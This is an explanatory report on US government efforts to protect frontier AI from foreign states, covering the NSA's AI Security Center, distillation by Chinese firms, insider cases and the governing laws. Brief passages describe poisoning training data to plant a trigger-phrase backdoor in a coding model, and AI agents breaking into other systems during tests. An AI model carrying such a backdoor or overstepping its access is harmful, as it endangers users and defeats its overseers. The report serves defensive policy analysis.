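# Government AI Security Programmes and the Role of Intelligence Agencies in Protecting Advanced AI

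## What is being protected, and which agencies protect it?

Government AI security programmes aim to stop foreign governments from stealing, copying or sabotaging a country's most capable artificial intelligence. In the United States, private companies build these systems, and their security staff are the first line of defence. Intelligence and security agencies have become more involved since 2023. They warn companies about foreign spies and publish advice on defence. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) also decides which new models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

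In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the models, research and people of American AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA named no country or incident in the quoted statement, and it had a reason to stress the danger at the time. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, describes the statement as an apparent reply to press reports that the NSA was weighing restrictions on research into codes and code-breaking.

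### What a frontier developer holds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without the owner's consent and without the safeguards of the public service. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, counted the weights among a developer's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

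Training methods are a different kind of asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. It cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power (2^(12/8)) for the same result.

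Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. A rival who had obtained this technique before publication would have gained no model, but could have made each later one more useful. A training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The advantage it gives is also temporary. Some techniques stay valuable for years, while competitors rediscover others within weeks.

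Methods are also harder to secure than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a method exists in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of its developers. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. Specialists consulted by the RAND team thought that the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Staff knowledge is therefore an asset in its own right.

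Unreleased research also needs protection. This includes models still in testing, plans for the next training run, and records of failed experiments, which can save a rival from repeating them. The last assets are the specialised chips that train and run models and the data centres that house them. Chips cannot be copied like files, but a foreign state may try to buy them through intermediaries, or study a data centre in order to break into it or damage it. A thief also needs chips to use stolen weights or methods.

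### Four threats

Theft of weights is the most direct threat. An intruder who has taken over an engineer's account might copy the files from a company's server and run the model abroad. Because the owner keeps its own copy, it may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall or disable the stolen copy.

Distillation means training a less capable model on another model's outputs, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes malicious when someone does it at scale without the owner's permission. For example, a company might open thousands of accounts under false names, put millions of questions to a competitor's model and train its own model on the answers. It can then imitate the competitor's model without breaking in or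 touching the weights. The main official document on the practice is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory about Chinese firms copying American models. It accepts distillation as a legitimate research technique but objects to covert, large-scale extraction that breaches the companies' terms of use and is often done through resellers that hide where the requests come from.

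A foreign intelligence service can also recruit or pressure insiders. An officer might offer a researcher money for the details of a training method, or threaten the researcher's relatives at home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists in AI and security about ways to obtain a company's methods. The specialists judged human intelligence, meaning spying through people, to be highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that employees give secrets away unprompted, in conference talks and casual conversation.

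In sabotage, unlike the other three, the attacker wants the model to fail or misbehave and may have no use for a copy. A foreign agent could add doctored examples to the training data so that a coding model writes insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears. Physical damage to a data centre would also count as sabotage. The second RAND report deals almost entirely with secrecy and mentions sabotage only briefly. The NSA defines AI security more broadly on its AI unit's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

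Real operations can combine these methods. An insider may copy the weights, and the weights may reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

### How an intelligence agency differs from other authorities

An intelligence agency collects information, much of it secretly and most of it about foreign governments and groups, and passes it to officials who make decisions. NSA says it produces foreign signals intelligence, which is information drawn from communications and other electronic signals, for policymakers and military forces. Intelligence agencies also do counterintelligence, which means trying to detect and stop spying by foreign services. An agency that reads a foreign service's messages may learn which company that service plans to attack before the company notices anything. The agency will often keep its source secret, because disclosure would show the foreign service how to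 avoid interception, so the company may receive a warning without ever learning how the agency knew.

A police force investigates crimes, gathers evidence that a court will accept, and arrests suspects, with the aim of bringing them to trial. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is unusual because it is both a police force and a member of the US intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that do intelligence work.

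Regulators make rules that companies must obey. The Commerce Department issued such a rule in November 2026 to close a gap in its export controls on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A standards body can't compel companies to follow its standards. The US standards body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page that the institute has since updated, lists its AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. Companies generally follow NIST's standards because customers expect it, or because a law or contract refers to them.

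The NSA's published work for AI companies looks more like that of a standards body than that of a regulator. The distillation advisory recommends but does not require that companies watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another.

### The American agencies

Responsibility is spread over several bodies, and only some of them belong to the intelligence community.

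| Body | Main job | Powers over private companies |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, including its AI Security Center | Intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems; the centre works on protecting AI from theft and attack | No general power to order a company to change its defences; shares intelligence and gives advice |
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States | Can obtain warrants and subpoenas and make arrests; does not set security rules |
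| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees and coordinates the intelligence community | None over how companies protect themselves |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Coordinates counterintelligence policy within the Director's office and warns industry about foreign spies | None; advice only |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure | Mostly advice; a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable systems |
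| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and has its own intelligence office | Sets security rules for its contractors and for nuclear secrets; no general authority over AI companies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models and develops standards, as part of NIST | None; companies take part by agreement |

Two of these bodies have recently changed their official names because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The AI Security Center has become the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.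 NSA (2026) used both new names in an October 2026 press release. The change is one of vocabulary, and the State Department's instructions for adopting the new term left legal language and historical records as they were, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. This report uses the older names below.

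CAISI's position is less settled than the table suggests. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' copy of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls the centre tiny and adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. In the same month, President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. This gave the head of the intelligence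 community a role in AI policy well beyond counterintelligence.

### The founding of the AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington. The decision to create it was prompted by an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the study also found adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems.

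The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* explains that the centre brought together work the agency was already doing. Nakasone placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA unit that works with private companies against foreign hackers. Its main stated purpose was to promote the safe adoption of AI in "national security systems" (the government's most sensitive computers) and the "defense industrial base" (the companies that supply the military). A commercial AI developer does not necessarily fall into either category. Helping such developers was an additional task. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Nakasone as saying that the centre would "also help industry understand the threats against their intellectual property".

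The NSA soon gave that additional task more prominence. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, reported that Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a 2024 conference that the agency could add value by protecting intellectual property and by defending models so that people use them properly. By December 2026 the NSA was presenting its work with the AI companies as a way to let them develop the technology securely and "at full speed". The centre's online mission statement still refers to national security systems and the defence industry, but on the same page the centre also promises to defend "the Nation's SI" together with industry.

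The AI Security Center's position within the NSA is uncertain. According to unnamed sources in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), the agency began a reorganisation in September 2026 that replaces its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI. Matishak wrote that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the AI Security Center. The AI Security Center was still issuing guidance under its new name on 20 October.

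### Protecting, testing and using AI

Discussion of spy agencies and AI often treats three activities as one. The first is protecting AI from foreign states, which covers the threats described above. The second is testing AI for dangerous things it could do or help someone do. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The third is using AI for intelligence work. The NSA wants AI to help its analysts search very large collections of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

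These roles are easy to confuse because the NSA protects AI companies, tests their models and uses them, and it deals with some of the same companies in each role. Its interests differ between roles. As a protector, it advises the company. As a tester, it may want access to an unreleased model, and the company may not welcome its findings. As a user, it is a customer with its own needs. The AI Security Center's publications also mix these roles. The guidance that the NSA issued with CAISI and CISA in October 2026 concerns AI agents that take harmful actions their users did not intend, such as breaking into other systems during a test, which can happen without a foreign spy.

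This report covers the protection of AI from foreign states and the testing of models by intelligence agencies. The Energy Department's best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, falls outside that scope. It is a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI, and NIST joined it in August (NIST, 2026).

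## What is known about foreign attempts to take American AI?

In the most detailed public accusation, made on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that six companies based in China had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The public evidence of spying by insiders is weaker. Prosecutors have brought two prominent cases against engineers at American AI companies but have not proved in either case that a foreign government was involved. No agency or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights.

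### The September 2026 advisory

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

The table lists what the agencies attribute to each company. Claude is Anthropic's family of models, GPT is OpenAI's, Gemini is Google's and Grok is xAI's. The details on Z.AI come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade-press analysis of the advisory.

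| Company | Period alleged | American models named | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and the ability to act as an agent, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
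| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, other Claude models and three Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent functions, for its Step 4 model |
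| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers restrict access to their models from China. According to the agencies, the six companies got round the restrictions with false accounts, shared subscriptions and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which SecureWorld treats as a sign of preparation.

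The agencies advise developers to start by detecting distillation, which they can do by comparing how much an account uses with what it pays and by looking closely at new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. If a developer suspects distillation, the agencies suggest making its answers less useful as training material, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning. They advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew of the change would switch to another route. But they want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change.

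According to SecureWorld, a practical problem is that a large business customer or a team running tests can look much like a distiller. Honest customers may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers than they paid for. The agencies also recommend that rival developers, cloud providers and resellers share information with one another, but do not say who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

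### How good is the evidence on distillation?

The agencies state conclusions about each company but do not include the account records or intercepted messages behind them. Developers have given some supporting evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that they had suffered distillation attacks, according to the national-security site Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to Chinese laboratories. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. These reports are consistent with the agencies' conclusions but may not be independent evidence for them, because the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of false accounts.

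The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed. It issued updated versions of R1 and V3 later that year, and the agencies may have meant those. If so, their end date is too early. The error is surprising in a document that three agencies checked and signed, but it does not show that the accusation is false.

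The claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy is harder to test. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 was initially trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of that amount. But the volume of copied answers is a poor guide to their value, because developers use them late in training, when a small number of good examples can change how a model reasons. The agencies do not estimate how well the Chinese models would have performed without the American data.

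The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's best-known figure, its published training cost of $5.6 million. They call it "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a direct attack on the claim that had persuaded markets a frontier model could be cheap. The agencies offer no cost estimate of their own.

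The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role is that the government "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and treats that statement as an inference. Even if the government knew about the campaigns, that would not show that it ordered them. The public evidence indicates that commercial firms ran them.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, as Chen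 and Li (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). These remarks defend distillation in general but do not address the allegation that the six companies used false accounts and disguised their requests.

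### Is distillation theft?

American officials often describe distillation as stealing. In parts of the advisory, the agencies use more careful wording and say that the companies violated the developers' terms of use. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, but breaking a contract is normally a civil matter, and the injured company can respond by closing the account and suing.

Trade-secret law gives developers an uncertain claim against distillers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts misrepresentation among the improper ways of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. But the Act expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, and a distiller could argue that putting questions to a public model is reverse engineering. The information must also be secret, and a developer that sells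 its model's answers to millions of customers will struggle to show that the answers are. Copyright is unlikely to help developers much either, since American law generally protects only works with a human author.

The developers' case is stronger where they have tried to keep something hidden. Several of them do not show users a model's full reasoning, because a rival could use it to teach another model the method as well as the answer. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of prompting models to write out this reasoning despite the restrictions, which would be closer to taking a secret than collecting ordinary answers is. But the agencies' list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, and it is difficult to see what Moonshot could have stolen from a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use.

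The harm that officials describe is mostly a loss of competitive advantage. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, urged companies to act against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American firms, the government-technology site MeriTalk reported. A rival that copies a leading model's answers can avoid much of the cost and risk of original research. Based on what the agencies have published, "large-scale breach of contract by deception" is a safer description than "theft". Whether "theft" is accurate depends on legal questions that the advisory does not address.

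### Linwei Ding and Google

The law is clearer when an employee takes confidential files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights.

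While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese company that offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. Prosecutors charged him with counts of theft of trade secrets, which requires no foreign link, and of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious offence and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

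In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of each kind. The Justice Department called it the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In an earlier ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria had let the espionage charges stand but called it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself, according to the business news site PYMNTS. After the trial he said it was a "real stretch" to find that Ding meant to help a Chinese state body when he uploaded files in spring 2023 (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*).

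On 20 August 2026 Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the seven for theft, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), stress in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that prosecutors had to show what Ding intended when he took the files, and that his plans at other times were only indirect evidence of that. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.

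The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the government proved a theft but did not prove that a state was behind it. A company in China is a different recipient from the Chinese government, even if the government might later benefit. Prosecutors have had the same difficulty outside AI. The Justice Department's first economic espionage case against a company owned by the Chinese state concerned a white pigment made by DuPont. The department dropped the case in the middle of the trial, as the law firm Sidley recounts in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

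In April 2025, Chhabria also said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The second insider case is still before the courts, and the accused has pleaded not guilty. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was plugged into the television's USB port. The room is regularly used to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. On 9 October the authorities arrested a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025.

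*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Cameras allegedly showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag. Investigators also cite questions about building a continuous audio recorder that someone typed into a chatbot account linked to his wife. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no charge against her. OpenAI found that the recorder's contents were encrypted, so the public does not know what it captured. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

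The evidence of a link to the Saudi government concerns travel. Prosecutors say the engineer held one-way tickets for his family to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and baby's tickets. After that flight was cancelled, a member of the Saudi military allegedly booked them one-way seats to Qatar. The defence replies that the service member is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. Both accounts appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Wall Street Journal. The lawyer had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the engineer's ticket "prepaid", according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026).

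Prosecutors have charged the OpenAI engineer only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and does not require proof of a foreign employer. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, by contrast, they charged two Twitter employees with acting as Saudi agents, accusing them of passing information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, to Saudi officials. The narrower charge against the engineer may mean that investigators lack proof of a foreign link, or that they are still looking for it.

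In November a judge ordered the release of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three friends (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). By early December prosecutors were asking the court to return him to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026)). His lawyer says he is obeying every condition of his release and will not flee (Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026)).

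### Chip smuggling

The Next Web notes that enforcement has been most active on hardware. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an employee of the chipmaker Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over server exports to China.

### What former officials told Congress

Congress has heard a more alarming account than the court cases support. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. Antipov (2026), writing for a Russian security news site in *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* ("Target number one is not the Pentagon but start-ups"), reported one complaint at the hearing, that the agencies do too little to protect private companies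 from Chinese spies.

The House Select Committee on China had held a similar hearing in June, where the witnesses included David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Some argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, and others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Former officials may know of classified incidents that they cannot describe in public. Their testimony is useful as informed opinion about where spies are looking, but outsiders cannot use it to count thefts or judge their seriousness.

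### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

None of these cases involves copying weights. The six Chinese companies allegedly collected answers, Ding took plans for computing systems, and the OpenAI recorder could have captured only speech.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since the owner may not notice one. Even Ding, an employee using Google's own network, continued his uploads for a year. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft might stay silent to protect its source, and a company might do so to protect its reputation. Theft of weights should eventually leave traces, such as a foreign model that behaves almost identically to an American one. However, distillation can produce some of the same resemblance, so this sign is hard to interpret.

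### Who gains from stressing the threat?

Most of the public evidence comes from organisations that stand to gain from it. A serious foreign threat helps the agencies justify requests for money, staff and a larger role in a new industry. The September advisory also supported an existing policy. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). SecureWorld interprets the advisory as the technical companion to that policy.

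The developers compete for customers with the firms they accuse, whose models are often cheaper. If lawmakers come to see Chinese models as stolen goods or as a security risk, American companies will face less competition. In November, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, announced a joint investigation report on the subject. The theft story also lets American developers explain their rivals' rapid progress without crediting the rivals' skill. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

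Companies and governments also have incentives to understate the threat. A company that admits to a breach may alarm customers and investors, and an agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source. The Chinese government has strong reason to deny wrongdoing by companies it presents as proof of national self-reliance. It issued its denial shortly before planned talks with Washington, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

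These motives justify asking for better evidence, which probably exists in the case of distillation. The American developers hold records of the suspect accounts, including their opening dates, payment methods and prompts. Independent researchers with access to a sample could check the dates and volumes the agencies have given, and perhaps the link to particular Chinese companies, without exposing any intelligence source.

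## Which laws and orders give American security agencies a role?

Two short sections of law and a handful of presidential directives give American security agencies their role in protecting AI. Nearly every instruction in them applies to an agency. The NSA and other agencies must write guidance, look for partners and collect intelligence, but AI companies can decline their help.

Statutes and presidential directives differ in how long they last and whom they can bind. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it, or until it expires under its own terms, and it can place duties on private companies. A presidential directive, such as an executive order or a national security memorandum, instructs the executive branch. Officials must follow it as far as the law allows, but it cannot give the president a power over companies that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted.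 A later president can revoke it without Congress. In both statutes and directives, "shall" requires an action and "may" permits one.

### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), on 24 October 2024. It says that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work. It set a government policy of protecting the AI property of companies, universities and civil society from foreign intelligence services, and of helping these groups where necessary.

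To carry out that policy, Biden gave White House staff and the office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities that would help agencies better spot threats to AI developers and chipmakers. The Director's office had 180 days to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or similar secrets. An investor could lose a deal because of that instruction, but the committee's power to act comes from a statute, not the memorandum.

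NSM-25 also gave the NSA a role in testing AI models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, was to be developers' main point of contact and lead unclassified tests of new models before release. The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to do "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much a model could help with hacking. Developers could refuse both kinds of test.

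The earliest of these deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration inherited the work. He left the memorandum in place for more than 16 months.

### Congress gives the AI Security Center a legal basis

The NSA set up its AI Security Center on its own initiative in 2023, and a later director could have closed it the same way. Congress changed that in December 2024 with the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025, which it passed as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Under U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, the NSA director "shall establish" the centre within 90 days and may not close it for three years, until late December 2027. To close it after that, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the decision at least six months beforehand.

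Congress requires the centre to promote the secure use of AI in the government's most sensitive systems and among military suppliers, and to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence". The statute defines that term as extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Distillers extract information about a model's behaviour, though a lawyer could argue over whether copying answers from a public service undermines the model's confidentiality. A catch-all clause avoids most such arguments by letting the director add "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

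Much of this gave existing work a legal basis. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) pointed out that the centre had already published its first unclassified guidance, on deploying AI systems securely. Senate drafts from the same year went further. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) would have given the centre a research test bed and let qualified researchers access companies' proprietary models. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 504* would have required the government to brief AI vendors on threats. Both drafts lapsed, and Section 6504 contains no duty to warn a company that a foreign service is targeting it.

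Two events in September 2026 showed the difference between a statute and an executive decision. The first was the NSA's reorganisation. Section 6504 places the AI Security Center "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center", the unit whose future Matishak found unclear. The NSA can move that unit within the agency, but if it dissolved the unit, the law would still place the AI Security Center there.

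The other was the switch to "super intelligence", which Trump ordered on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order could not change the centre's name in Section 6504, because only Congress can amend a statute.

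### Guidance against theft by foreign states

A year later, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) amended Section 6504 of the previous year's defence act to require guidance from the AI Security Center "to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The amendment has been in force since 18 December 2025. The 2026 act also has its own Section 6504, which concerns chaplains at the CIA.

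In writing it, the NSA director "shall" do three things:

- identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by states;
- identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a rival state to advance, or to compromise AI systems, if it gained access to them;
- identify ways to detect, resist and recover from states' cyber attacks.

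The supply-chain task is the most useful to a developer with a limited security budget. Suppose a rival could save a year of work by obtaining a company's training code but would learn little from its customer records. The company should protect the code first, and an agency that knows what foreign laboratories lack is well placed to advise it to do so.

The wording is mostly about computer security. Congress asked for strategies against "cyber threats" and did not mention recruited employees or hidden recorders, although the specialists RAND consulted considered spying through people highly feasible. The NSA is free to cover such methods, but the text does not require it to.

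The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, and may supply computing power for joint work. Neither the NSA nor a company has to work with the other, even if asked.

The director "shall publish" the finished guidance, but only to the agencies, researchers and companies that the director considers appropriate, "at unclassified or classified levels". The published guidance might therefore be a classified document that a few company employees with security clearances can read. Congress set no deadline for the guidance, though it gave the NSA 90 days to establish the centre.

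In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood proposed a House bill that would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" covering weak points in advanced data centres and at leading developers. According to the summary on congress.wiki (2025), the NSA would also have had to consider at what point security needs would require heavy government involvement, and to outline a plan for highly secure, government-run AI systems. Section 6601 lists similar tasks but leaves out the government-run project.

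The rest of the 2026 act adds little to the agencies' powers over AI companies. It requires the intelligence community to keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's products off its own systems. It funds intelligence work according to a classified schedule, so outsiders cannot see how much goes to protecting AI. Under Section 6301 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), this money does not authorise any intelligence activity that the Constitution or another law does not already permit.

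### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which withdrew NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum described NSM-25 as outdated and said it had imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, saw the withdrawal as a loss of safeguards. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

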